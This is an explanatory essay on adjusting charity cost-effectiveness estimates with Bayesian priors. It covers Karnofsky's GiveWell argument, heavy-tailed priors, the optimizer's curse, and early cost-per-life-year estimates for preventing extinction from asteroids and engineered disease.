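Toby Ord, a philosopher at the charity Giving What We Can, doubted that error grows as fast as Karnofsky assumed, and in the comments he suggested an error of X/2 or the square root of X instead. Halving the error changes little, since the adjusted value still rises to a peak and then falls, though the peak is 1 instead of 0.5. With the square root, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X + 1), which never falls as X grows. It is 0.91 for an estimate of 10 and 0.99 for an estimate of 100. With a fixed error, the adjusted value rises in proportion to the estimate, without limit. So the claim that larger estimates count for less holds only if error grows faster than the square root of the estimate.

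Karnofsky defended his assumption by saying that a back-of-the-envelope estimate has about the same chance of being entirely wrong whatever its size. If he had calculated that bed nets save a life for $0.0001, he wrote, he would have immediately suspected a mistake. This argument is persuasive for an invented figure, like the mugger's, but less so for a calculation whose size comes from a well-understood input, such as the number of people a disaster would kill.

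### The same calculation in powers of ten

Charities differ in cost-effectiveness by factors of ten or a hundred, which a normal distribution describes badly. Later versions of the argument mostly use a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies by ten.

Suppose the prior is centered at 1x, the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.5 steps, so that about two thirds of programs lie between 0.3x and 3x. Someone then estimates that a program is worth 10,000x, four steps up. The adjusted value moves a share of those four steps:

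share = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

If the error is 1 step, the share is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or one fifth. The adjusted value lies 0.8 steps above the center, at about 6x. If the error is 3 steps, the share is 0.25 ÷ 9.25, and the adjusted value is about 1.3x.

Both of these figures are medians, so the true value is as likely to lie above them as below. The means are higher, about 11x and 2.4x, because a log-normal distribution is lopsided. Multiplying 6x by ten adds 54x, while dividing it by ten subtracts only about 5x. A donor who wants to do the most good on average should use the mean. In the second case, though, most of the 2.4x comes from the prior, which has a mean of 1.9x on its own.

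Guy Srinivasan, a commenter on GiveWell's first post, noticed that Amodei's write-up had confused the mean with the median. He redid the calculations with means and found that it was still hard for a very uncertain estimate to produce a large adjusted value.

The logarithmic scale makes a bigger difference to how larger claims are treated. With an error of 1 step, an estimate of 1,000,000x has an adjusted median of about 16x, compared with 6x for an estimate of 10,000x, so the larger claim now counts for more. Karnofsky said that his analysis carried over if one measured impact by the logarithm of lives saved, but this is true only if a larger estimate is also uncertain by more powers of ten, which is a stronger assumption than the one he started with.

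### Who chooses the prior

BeerAdvocate can use the average rating of all the beers on its site as a prior. Karnofsky asked whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average for deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, but nobody has measured any of these averages.

The choice matters a great deal, as David Barry showed in a comment on the post. He started with an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, save a life for about $100, and assumed that this put them in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical charity saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of 10, the typical charity does so for $260. Barry guessed that GiveWell's view was close to the first and Giving What We Can's to the second, in which case the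 two groups disagreed mainly about how much charities vary. (He later realized that he should have adjusted the $100 as well.)

Karnofsky did not offer a number for the prior. He believed his intuition drew on far more information than he could write down, and that a formula would throw much of it away. He preferred to state his intuitions openly and let other people challenge them, though he admitted that going with your gut can be an excuse for believing what you want to. Amodei also thought the formula was more useful for showing that raw estimates mislead than for computing better ones.

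That leaves an outsider with little to check. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, also questioned whether experience can supply the prior. People mostly see the effects of their own actions when those effects are small and short-lived, which tells them little about the best attempts to influence the whole world. Kaas warned that whoever made the estimate may already have lowered it because it looked too good, in which case applying a skeptical prior counts the same doubt twice.

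A commenter on *Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011), a philosophy blog post that endorsed Karnofsky's argument, suggested using a range of probabilities instead of a single prior in poorly understood cases. A range represents ignorance more accurately, but a donor would still need another rule to choose between two programs whose ranges overlap.

### Heavy tails

In the comments on GiveWell's second post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that someone with a normal prior could not believe in some past successes, even in hindsight. Under such a prior, the chance that a program is seven standard deviations above the average is less than one in a hundred billion. Yet vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones, and smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution in farming did enormous good.

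Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a related objection, which Kaas repeats. If the prior is 0, the estimate is 10 and each has a standard deviation of 1, the formula returns 5, which is almost impossible under either one. A gap that large between the prior and the estimate is a reason to suspect that the prior was wrong.

Karnofsky agreed that nobody should literally hold a normal prior about lives saved, but thought a log-normal prior was defensible. Ord thought even a log-normal prior had too thin an upper tail, and added that it assigns no probability to programs doing harm.

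*On Priors* (Dickens, 2016) compared the log-normal with a Pareto distribution, in which high values are much more common. Under a Pareto prior, each doubling of impact cuts the number of programs by about the same factor. The parameter α sets how quickly the number falls, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Dickens put GiveDirectly's cash transfers at the median, with a value of 1, and took three rough estimates from his earlier work: 11 for the Against Malaria Foundation, 20,000 for a campaign to help farmed animals, and 10⁴⁰ for reducing existential risk, the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. He set the errors in these estimates at 0.3, 0.8 and 2 powers of ten, respectively.

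| Prior | Malaria nets (estimate: 11) | Animal campaign (estimate: 20,000) | Existential risk (estimate: 10⁴⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, standard deviation 0.5 | 5.8 | 16 | 225 |
| Log-normal, standard deviation 1 | 9.0 | 419 | 10⁸ |
| Log-normal, standard deviation 1.5 | 10 | 2,231 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 6.8 | 34 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 8.5 | 743 | 6 × 10³⁰ |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 9.4 | 2,667 | 3 × 10³⁴ |

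The log-normal rows are medians and the Pareto rows are means, but this explains almost none of the gap, since the mean corresponding to the median of 225 is only about 420. Across the six priors, the estimates for nets differ by at most a factor of two, while those for existential risk differ by a factor of about 10³², so the choice of prior effectively determines the existential-risk estimate.

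The two distributions discount in different ways. The first log-normal prior in the table keeps one seventeenth of the powers of ten in the existential risk estimate, which turns 40 into about 2.4. For very large estimates, a Pareto prior instead multiplies the estimate by a constant:

adjusted mean = estimate × e^(−(α − ½)s²)

Here s is the error on a natural-log scale, on which 2 powers of ten is about 4.6. With α at 3, the constant is about 10⁻²³. This discount is the same for every large estimate with that error, so a claim ten times larger is still worth ten times as much. The discount is very sensitive to the error. Raising the error from 2 to 2.2 powers of ten would lower the result from about 10¹⁷ to about 10¹².

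Dickens settled on the log-normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5. He reasoned that effects that multiply as they spread tend to produce a log-normal distribution. Published cost-effectiveness estimates for health programs roughly fitted one too, but they were few, covered only health, and did not come from a random sample of programs. He relied heavily on his own reactions to the results. He valued $1 for nets as much as $6 to $8 for GiveDirectly, which is close to the 5.8 in the table. He could not accept that $1 for AI safety was worth $94 quadrillion for GiveDirectly, as the Pareto prior with α at 3 implies. He conceded that this "isn't great reasoning". If a prior is chosen because it gives an acceptable answer about AI safety, it can't serve as evidence that the answer is right.

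The 225 also depends heavily on the size of the error Dickens assumed. He first set the error for existential risk at 4 powers of ten, then lowered it to 2 after deciding that he was counting the same doubt twice. With his original error, the formula gives about 4, which is below his figure for nets.

In a comment on the essay, Shulman argued that a model should assign weight to several possible distributions and update those weights on the evidence. Dickens agreed that even a 10% chance of a Pareto distribution would make high estimates count for much more. A simple weighted average, with 90% on the first log-normal result and 10% on the Pareto result for α = 3, is about 10¹⁶. A skeptic who relies on a thin-tailed prior must therefore be almost certain that the tail is thin, and the data on charities don't support that much certainty.

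### Whether the argument dismisses every unprecedented risk

MIRI, which works on AI safety and so had a stake in the dispute, paid for Kaas's essay. Kaas assumed that work on existential risk either achieves its estimated effect or achieves nothing. He compared Anna Salamon's estimate that research on AI risk saves a present-day life for about 10 cents with a figure of $1,000 per life for international aid. With these figures, aid is more cost-effective only if Salamon's estimate has less than a one in 10,000 chance of being right, even if people not yet born count for nothing.

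Kaas used an imaginary coin to show how extreme a prior can be. The coin always lands heads if humanity has a vast future to protect and can protect it, and is fair otherwise. Under a normal prior, a value ten standard deviations from the central value is about 10²² times less likely than the central value. Offsetting that would take about 72 heads in a row, but most people would change their minds after far fewer.

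This is a good argument against a normal prior, but it supports Salamon's estimate less well. The all-or-nothing bet ignores the possibility that an estimate is 10,000 times too high without being worthless. Kaas himself expected organizations to overstate their own effectiveness.

Shulman took the objection further with his "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity is likely to survive and spread beyond Earth, then past work on tracking dangerous asteroids was immensely cost-effective, because it protected so many future lives. But a thin-tailed prior implies that no charity is immensely cost-effective. This leads to the strange result that a belief about charities implies humanity will die out early or never achieve much.

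Nick Beckstead, another philosopher, suggested in a comment on Kaas's essay that the prior should cover all the effects of an action, including the remote ones. If the future may be vast, saving a child in Uganda also affects that future, and so does almost everything else people do. A thin-tailed prior about how actions compare with one another is then compatible with a long future. Beckstead also thought the prior should describe what people could reasonably have expected at the time. Smallpox vaccination turned out extremely well, but so do some stocks, and their success alone doesn't show that investors had underpriced them.

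Karnofsky took the same position, whereas Dickens accepted Shulman's conclusion, according to a comment on *On Priors*. The reply works only if ordinary charity affects the far future on a comparable scale. Kaas roughly estimated one such effect, earlier settlement of space, and found that saving a life in a poor country was worth about as much as lowering extinction risk by one part in billions of billions. Effects on political stability or the safety of new technology could be larger, but nobody in the exchange had a way to estimate them.

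Karnofsky replied to Kaas that he agreed with the essay's title and always had. In his view, the adjustment rules out a charity that appeals only to the size of the stakes and has no strong argument for its own impact. He also argued that evidence can overcome a tiny prior. If a computer picks a whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, any particular number starts with a chance of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, yet someone can be confident which number it picked after one look at the screen. He is right about the mathematics, but the screen gives direct evidence. Someone who funds work to prevent extinction never sees the disaster that would have happened without it, so they have to rely on weaker signs, such as whether the reasoning survives criticism.

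The 2011 argument leaves room for work on unprecedented risks, but under it, large stakes can't make up for a missing account of how the work would help. Karnofsky still did not want to reduce the question to one corrected number. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* rejects the idea that people should act on a probability like any other once they have adjusted it for priors and uncertainty. It favors "cluster thinking", which makes people more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discussed Karnofsky's post as a possible remedy for the tendency of top-ranked options to disappoint. By then, he was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving.

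## Why the option with the highest estimate tends to disappoint

Karnofsky wanted donors to correct each estimate for its own error, but choosing among many estimates creates a further problem. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the highest one is probably too high because of error, so the program it describes will tend to do less good than predicted. James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper.

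*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a simple example. Three options each have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each one separately, with normally distributed errors that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate is disappointed by 0.85 on average. The average disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. With thirty, it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook by Russell and Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011).

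The general proof is short and does not need normal distributions. Call the option with the highest estimate A and the option that is truly best B. Then

A's estimate − A's true value ≥ A's estimate − B's true value ≥ B's estimate − B's true value

The first step holds because B is truly at least as good as A, and the second because A has the highest estimate. The last difference averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. A's estimate is therefore, on average, either too high or exactly right.

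Disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values, because luck alone then decides which one gets the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, and reported an average disappointment of 0.22. The simulation was faulty, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the figure to 0.54. With true values of −2, 0 and 2, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, but the average disappointment is still 0.21, four times the figure originally reported for that case.

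The optimizer's curse is weaker when estimates share errors. If two estimates are always too high or too low by the same amount, the error does not affect which one is higher, so picking the higher one does not favor overestimates.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is excessive optimism rather than bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest one is still the best bet, and the donor only needs to expect less from it than the estimate suggests. But if some estimates are much noisier than others, the donor may also choose the wrong option.

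### Cash transfers against AI research

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine could be off by almost 20 coins either way, and the highest was 60. Each of those nine boxes held 45 coins.

Suppose a donor compares ten cash transfer programs with ten AI research projects, and all twenty are really worth 10x the benchmark. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1x for cash and 10x for AI research. On average, the highest estimate will be about 11.5x among the cash programs and about 25x among the AI projects. The highest of all twenty estimates will belong to an AI project 99.7% of the time.

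In this case the donor loses nothing by choosing the AI project, since every program is worth the same. But suppose the true values in both groups vary around 10x with a standard deviation of 5x, while the errors stay as they were:

| Group | Average estimate for the best-looking program | Average true value of that program |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 17.8x | 17.5x |
| AI research | 27.2x | 13.4x |

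An AI project still has the highest estimate about nine times in ten. The donor would do more good by ignoring the AI estimates and funding the cash program with the highest estimate.

This result depends on the assumption that AI projects vary no more in true value than cash programs do. If their true values had a standard deviation of 20x, the AI project with the highest estimate would have an estimate of about 44x and a true value of about 37x, and funding it would be the right choice. People who favor AI research tend to believe that true values vary roughly this widely, because preventing a catastrophe would be worth so much. The errors in real estimates are also much larger than in the example. GiveWell's figure for GiveDirectly, which several randomized trials support, turned out to be too low by a factor of three to four, and Dickens assumed that estimates for work on existential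 risk are typically off by a factor of 100.

### Updating from a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before ranking the options, using the same kind of formula as Karnofsky's. Muehlhauser, who later worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, called this solution "rather straightforward".

The formula works perfectly in the example above, where the prior is known. It moves the AI estimate only a fifth of the way from 10x to 27.2x, to 13.4x, and leaves the cash estimate almost unchanged. A cash program now has the highest adjusted estimate nine times in ten. The donor is also no longer disappointed on average, because each adjusted estimate equals the average true value of programs with that estimate.

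As Ben-Haim notes, the difficulty is where the distributions come from. Suppose the ten AI estimates have a standard deviation of about 22x and the highest is 44x. That pattern could come from true values with a standard deviation of 20x and errors with a standard deviation of 10x, or from true values with 10x and errors with 20x. The top project is worth about 37x on average in the first case and about 17x in the second, which is slightly less than the best-looking cash program. The donor could tell the two cases apart only by learning how similar projects had turned out.

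Tanae Rao tried the remedy on GiveWell's top charities in *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*. The main effect was on New Incentives, which pays Nigerian families to have their children vaccinated and ranked second before the adjustment. The ranking did not change when Rao included an eighth of the estimated uncertainty, but New Incentives fell to third when he included a quarter and to fourth when he included half or all of it.

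Rao concluded that analysts should model the uncertainty in every input. If they count only the margins of error that trials report, they will penalize a charity whose trials were small but closely matched its program more than one whose trials were large but took place somewhere very different. Rao has since stopped endorsing some of the post's arguments. The post's prior was also extremely skeptical, with a mean of about 3x and a standard deviation of about 1.5x. GiveWell's 2022 funding bar of 10x is at least four standard deviations above that mean, so almost no program would reach it under this prior. Rao used a normal distribution for mathematical convenience and acknowledged that it was probably unsuitable.

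### Ranking by a low percentile

Noah Haber proposed a different rule in *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem*, which shared first prize in GiveWell's 2022 contest for critiques of its models. Haber would give each key input a range of possible values, run many simulations, and rank programs by a low point in the results, such as the 20th percentile, which a program has an 80% chance of exceeding. This figure is further below the central estimate when the inputs are more uncertain, so programs with more uncertain inputs drop in the ranking.

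GiveWell praised the entry for showing that ignoring uncertainty may lead a charity evaluator to do less good overall, even if the evaluator isn't averse to risk. But GiveWell worried that full simulations would make its models harder for outsiders to follow.

The rule doesn't require a prior, but the size of its correction is arbitrary. With normal errors, the 20th percentile lies 0.84 standard deviations below the estimate, which happens to be close to the average disappointment of 0.85 for three equally good options. For ten such options, the average disappointment is 1.54, so the rule removes only a little over half of it. In the example with varying true values, the 20th percentile is about 17.0x for the best-looking cash program and 18.8x for the best-looking AI project, so the donor would still choose AI research more often than not.

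The rule has the opposite fault for long shots. If a research grant has a 10% chance of helping and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, the 20th percentile of its benefit is zero, however much good it would do if it succeeded. A donor might reject such a grant because they dislike risk, but that is different from correcting for lucky errors.

GiveWell decided against the rule in December 2023, mainly because it had already lowered many of its inputs. For example, it counts only 13% of the measured effect of deworming on income, and ranking deworming by the 20th percentile of its estimate would penalize it again for much the same doubt. GiveWell said that if it corrected its final figures, it would first remove the existing discounts and then pull each result toward a prior for that program.

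### Adjusting each input

GiveWell prefers to correct the inputs one at a time. For vitamin A supplements, it counts 74% of the fall in child deaths that a Cochrane review reports. Many of the trials date from the 1980s and 1990s, when standards were looser. Vitamin A is also thought to save lives mainly by preventing measles and diarrhea, but its measured effects on those diseases are smaller than the fall in deaths suggests. GiveWell accepts the evidence for seasonal malaria drugs with little adjustment, because those trials were well conducted and largely agree.

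The argument for this approach is that people can judge a single input more easily than the final cost-effectiveness multiple. GiveWell's staff have some idea how much a childhood pill could plausibly raise an adult's income, but little idea whether a deworming program should be rated 8x or 16x. Separate adjustments also make mistakes easier to find.

GiveWell found that it had not always followed its own method. It had estimated insecticide resistance in each country by averaging tests that expose mosquitoes to insecticide and count how many die. The results are so noisy that in many countries they range from 0% to 100%. GiveWell had used the averages without correcting them for noise, and so reduced its estimate of the effect of nets by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighboring Nigeria. This adjustment alone made nets look about twice as effective in Nigeria as in Chad, and GiveWell thought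 it might have directed money away from Chad. It planned to pull the national figures toward a regional average or use a published model that does something similar.

GiveWell had made a similar mistake with the rotavirus vaccine. Its data implied that rotavirus causes 36% of young children's diarrhea deaths in Bauchi, Nigeria, but only 2% in Bihar, India, a difference GiveWell found implausible. It warned that dividing data by age, region and disease makes it especially easy to choose options whose estimates are high because of noise.

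If every input is a sound best guess, this method corrects for the curse before the options are ranked. But the adjustments are also estimates and can be wrong. GiveWell's staff once chose figures between 7% and 25% for deworming, and a program that happens to get a generous adjustment ranks higher. GiveWell acknowledges that it can't tell whether its adjustments make its estimates more accurate, because it rarely observes the true values. It could at least compare Chad with Nigeria, whereas someone estimating how much a grant for AI research lowers the chance of a catastrophe has no similar case to use for comparison.

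### When the model leaves something out

All three remedies correct the numbers in a model but cannot add what it leaves out. GiveWell's old model of GiveDirectly left out the gains to recipients' neighbors. A simulation would have varied the model's inputs but counted those gains as zero in every run. Neither adjusting the effect on recipients nor choosing a low percentile would have fixed the omission. An analyst who updates from a prior can assume a larger error to allow for omissions, but has to guess how much larger.

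Programs also tend to rank higher when their models leave out possible harms, because the omission raises their estimates. For example, if a model of AI safety research leaves out the chance that the research speeds up dangerous technology, even its worst simulated outcome will not include that harm.

GiveWell tries to guard against structural errors in its models by looking at outside evidence, such as expert opinion. It interviewed decision-makers at an asset manager, a global health nonprofit and two investment firms, and none of them would rely entirely on a quantitative model. GiveWell has no consistent method for weighing this evidence against its estimates, and admits that using it could make its decisions less consistent.

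### Chris Smith's objection

Chris Smith, who was once chiefly responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models, argued in a 2019 essay on Coverage Critic that the formal remedy requires knowledge that donors to speculative causes do not have. An organization with long records of its estimates and their results could work out how much to discount a new estimate. But the effects of most charitable programs have never been rigorously measured, and for new causes no such records could exist yet.

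He called the remedy a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for the mistake of replacing a hard problem with a simple method that would work if people had something they usually lack. In this case, writing down a prior and calculating replaces the hard problem of deciding how to act when nobody understands the uncertainty well.

Smith's objection also applies to the probabilities in the estimates. Experience with coins supports giving a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, but an atheist who puts the chance of an all-powerful god at 2% would struggle to explain why it isn't 0.5%. Smith tried to estimate the chance that someone would develop a working computer emulation of a human brain in his lifetime. He first thought of 1 in 10,000, then of 1 in 100, and settled on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. If a donor multiplied the probability by an enormous benefit, the result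 would be 100 times larger with Smith's second number than with his first.

He also rejected the idea that someone who knows nothing about several possibilities should treat them as equally likely. That assumption can be harmless. If a friend is waiting in a café one block away and you don't know in which direction, you can assume even odds, start walking and turn back if necessary. But suppose researchers have shown that a vitamin helps at one dose, and a charity gives out three times as much. Assuming even odds that the benefit rises faster or slower than the dose would hide the fact that nobody has tested the larger dose, so it would be better to ask someone who knows about vitamins.

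Smith applied the same criticism to Karnofsky's preference for intuition over explicit calculation. He found the preference odd because anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation, even if the prior has little support. He suspected Karnofsky was recommending ordinary critical thinking, and that calling it Bayesian made it seem more rigorous than it was.

One reply is that donors have to choose anyway. Smith quotes Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, who wrote that you must "cash out all your uncertainty into a credence" (a degree of belief, stated as a probability) to act. Smith answered that he can decide without using probabilities. That is true, but a donor who funds the highest estimate without choosing a prior gets the same result as someone whose prior is too wide to have any effect. In the comparison of cash with AI research, funding the highest estimate is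 usually the worse choice.

A rough prior can improve on this even if it is wrong. Suppose the donor in that example believed that true values varied by 8x, when they really varied by 5x. The best-looking cash program would still rank higher on average, at 17.7x against 16.7x. If the donor believed they varied by 10x, the AI project would rank higher, at 18.6x against 17.8x. The formal remedy can therefore work when the prior is moderately wrong, but in this case it fails when the prior is off by a factor of two, and Smith was worried about guesses that could be off by a factor of 100.

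The curse also affects informal judgment, as Smith recognized. A donor who ranks causes by how promising they feel will tend to pick one they have overrated. Smith suggested favoring opportunities that look good under several different models, and gave bed nets as an example. Trials show that nets save lives, malaria has tended to decline where people receive them, and separate evidence supports each step from the insecticide to the fall in cases. A conclusion supported by several models is less likely to be badly wrong, provided the models don't share the same mistake. But a donor who chooses whichever option looks good under the most models will still sometimes pick one that did so by luck.

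Smith also recommended funding work whose results people can measure soon, partly to learn when their probability estimates are reliable. Comparing those estimates with the results would supply some of the data that the formal remedy needs. The comparison would be most useful for causes similar to those already tested, and would help less in judging how far to trust an estimate for preventing an event that has never happened.

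## The first estimates for preventing extinction

An estimate for preventing human extinction has the same form as GiveWell's formula but uses a different burden. The burden is the chance that humanity dies out multiplied by all the years of life people would otherwise have lived, rather than a yearly death rate, as it is for malaria. The effect is the fraction of that chance of extinction that a program removes.

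cost per life-year = cost ÷ (chance of extinction × fraction removed × life-years at stake)

A bed net protects a child for about two years, and GiveWell can count the children protected. The life-years lost to extinction depend on how long humanity would otherwise last and whether future people count. If they do, even a tiny chance of preventing extinction can have a huge expected benefit.

Several early estimates dealt with asteroids, a risk that is relatively easy to estimate because astronomers know roughly how often objects of each size hit the Earth. Open Philanthropy's *asteroid detection* describes the risk as well understood compared with climate change or nuclear war. The human toll of a large impact is harder to estimate, because only one impact in recorded history has done serious damage.

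### Posner's price for the human race

In *Catastrophe* (2004), the US federal judge Richard Posner applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, bioterrorism, climate change and accidents at particle accelerators. He multiplied the dollar value of a loss by its probability and compared the result with what governments were spending.

In a talk reported by the magazine Reason, he estimated that a plague attack that killed 100 million Americans would cost $1 quadrillion, made up of $700 trillion for the deaths, at $7 million per life, and $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The US government was then spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. That equals the expected annual loss if the chance of an attack is 1 in 500,000 a year, so anyone who thinks the chance is much higher has a reason to consider spending more.

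Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, according to a hostile review in Mises Daily. That is under $100,000 for each person alive in 2004, and less than his figure for the plague, although extinction would kill more than 60 times as many people. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, agreed that all four risks deserved more effort, but found that Posner had applied his framework unevenly and relied on separate arguments for each risk.

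### Matheny's asteroid system

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated a cost per year of life instead of pricing the whole species. Jason Matheny considered a system that would find dangerous asteroids over the next century and deflect them. Later works supply the inputs for a reconstruction:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an impact by an object at least 10 km wide | 1 in 100 million a year, or 1 in a million a century | Record of past impacts |
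| Chance that such an impact ends humanity | 100% | Assumed |
| Share of the risk that the system removes | 50% | Assumed |
| Life-years at stake | 10 billion people × 1.6 million years = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | Assumed, from how long *Homo erectus* lasted |
| Cost over the century | About $20 billion | Implied by the other figures |

The system lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 2 million, which saves 8 billion life-years in expectation. Dividing the $20 billion cost by 8 billion gives Matheny's result of $2.50 per life-year.

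The impact rate and the 50% come from AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, which cites Matheny for the 50%. The life-years and the result come from *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017). It gives the cost as $1 billion, but with these inputs that would work out to about 13 cents per life-year. A cost of $20 billion is also closer to the budget AI Impacts took from a 2010 report, which was $250 million a year for surveys and a deflection test. Over a century that would be $25 billion, or about $3 per life-year.

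Only the impact rate is based on a long record. The 50% figure is especially doubtful because AI Impacts notes that current technology may be unable to deflect an object large enough to cause extinction.

### The same future, applied to engineered disease

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie took Matheny's estimate of humanity's future, rounded it to 10¹⁶ life-years, and applied it to biological weapons. They considered spending $250 billion over a century to bring the world's health systems up to international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that it would remove only 1% of the extinction risk, because anyone who designed a disease to kill everyone would try to defeat the usual defenses.

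No record shows how often such a disease appears, so they estimated the chance in three ways. One was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median estimate for an engineered disease was 2% by 2100. Another used a risk assessment of laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, which implied a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They multiplied this by what they called a "somewhat arbitrary" 1 in 10,000 chance that the pandemic would end humanity.

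The remaining method extrapolated from past attacks and wars. Biological and chemical attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. If this pattern holds for attacks far deadlier than any on record, about 14 in every million attacks would kill more than 5 billion people. The estimate assumes one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack of that size would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million.

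The survey gave a cost of $0.13 to $5 per life-year, the laboratory method $31 to $1,600, and the record of attacks and wars $18 to $50. The highest figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. All the other inputs were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the estimated chance of extinction.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that reducing extinction risk was at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity. But Elizabeth Barnes pointed out, in a comment on Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), that their comparison goes straight from attacks that kill up to 100,000 people to extinction. It leaves out pandemics like the 1918 flu, which killed more than 50 million people. Better health systems would also help against such pandemics.

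### Newberry's revision

In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021), Toby Newberry evaluated the surveys that astronomers had carried out since the 1990s, at a cost of about $600 million, instead of Matheny's hypothetical system. Newberry asked how much the surveys' results could be expected to be worth before anyone knew them.

For asteroids 1 to 10 km wide, he put the chance of an impact at 1 in 5,000 per century and the expected deaths from an impact at 1.9 billion, a quarter of the population. He assumed that early warning would give a 1 in 20 chance of averting the harm, which would save an expected 19,000 lives at about $31,600 each. For larger asteroids, he put the chance of an impact at 1 in 1.5 million per century and the chance that an impact would end humanity at 1%. If humanity stays on Earth and avoiding extinction would allow 10¹⁴ more people to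 live, the cost is $18,000 per life.

Matheny's $2.50 per life-year is $250 for a life of 100 years, so Newberry's $18,000 is 72 times as high. Newberry lowers the assumed chance that an impact causes extinction from 100% to 1%, which multiplies the cost by 100, and lowers the assumed effectiveness from 50% to 5%, which multiplies it by another 10. His shorter future and lower impact rate multiply it by 1.6 and 1.5, and his smaller budget divides it by about 33. The estimates therefore differ mainly because of guesses, and very little because of the impact rate, which scientists can study.

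The surveys have tracked more than 95% of near-Earth asteroids over 1 km wide, lowering the estimated chance of one hitting in the next century to about 1 in 120,000. Newberry estimated that finding the rest for $1.2 billion would cost $75,000 per life saved. For extinction-level asteroids he gave just under $1,800 per life, but that calculation treats the whole future as lost in an impact and omits the 1% factor he had used before. Including that factor raises the cost to about $180,000 per life.

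### How many lives to count

Matheny's system, spread evenly over the century, costs $200 million a year and removes a 1 in 200 million chance of extinction each year. Keeping those figures fixed and changing only the life-years at stake gives the following:

| Life-years counted | Number | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 2.47 × 10¹¹ | $160,000 |
| 10 billion people indefinitely, discounted at 5% a year | 2 × 10¹¹ | $200,000 |
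| 10 billion people indefinitely, discounted at 1% a year | 10¹² | $40,000 |
| 10 billion people for 1.6 million years, no discount | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | $2.50 |
| Settlement of the Solar System, no discount | 10²⁹ | Less than a trillionth of a dollar |

The last row uses Newberry's figure of 10²⁷ future lives and assumes that each lasts a century. The highest cost in the table is more than 10¹⁷ times the lowest. Some people assume far more future lives. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* gives an illustrative estimate of 3.04 × 10³⁹ lives per dollar. Its author once accepted this kind of conclusion but now doubts it, partly because it rests on so little empirical evidence.

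The first row uses a number from Gregory Lewis and follows a "person-affecting" view, on which creating a happy person does no good, or much less good than helping someone who already exists. In 2018 there were 7.6 billion people, with an average of about 32.5 years left to live. On this view the large asteroids that Matheny studied are a low priority, because they kill only about 76 people a year on average (7.6 billion people divided by 100 million years).

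Yet Matheny also wrote that asteroid defense would be worth $16 billion to $32 billion a year even if humanity expected to die out within a generation, as RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports. Smaller asteroids, 1 to 10 km wide, can explain a figure of that size. With Newberry's inputs, they would have killed an average of 3,800 people a year before the surveys, an annual loss of about $27 billion at $7 million per life.

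A study by Asa Palley and colleagues, forthcoming in *Management Science*, uses a decision tree with more than 200 branches to assess the threat from asteroids. According to the Darden School of Business, where Palley teaches, it found that asteroids under 140 meters now pose a greater combined threat than those over 500 meters. Astronomers have found almost all of the large ones but almost none of the estimated 150,000 small ones. The $700 million Vera Rubin telescope in Chile was worth its cost if a life is valued at more than $1.18 million, and adding an $800 million space telescope was worthwhile above $3 million per life. Both pass easily at the $14.2 million per life used by a US road safety agency. Neither result depends on counting future generations, but both thresholds are hundreds of times the roughly $5,000 that GiveWell estimates it costs to avert a death with bed nets.

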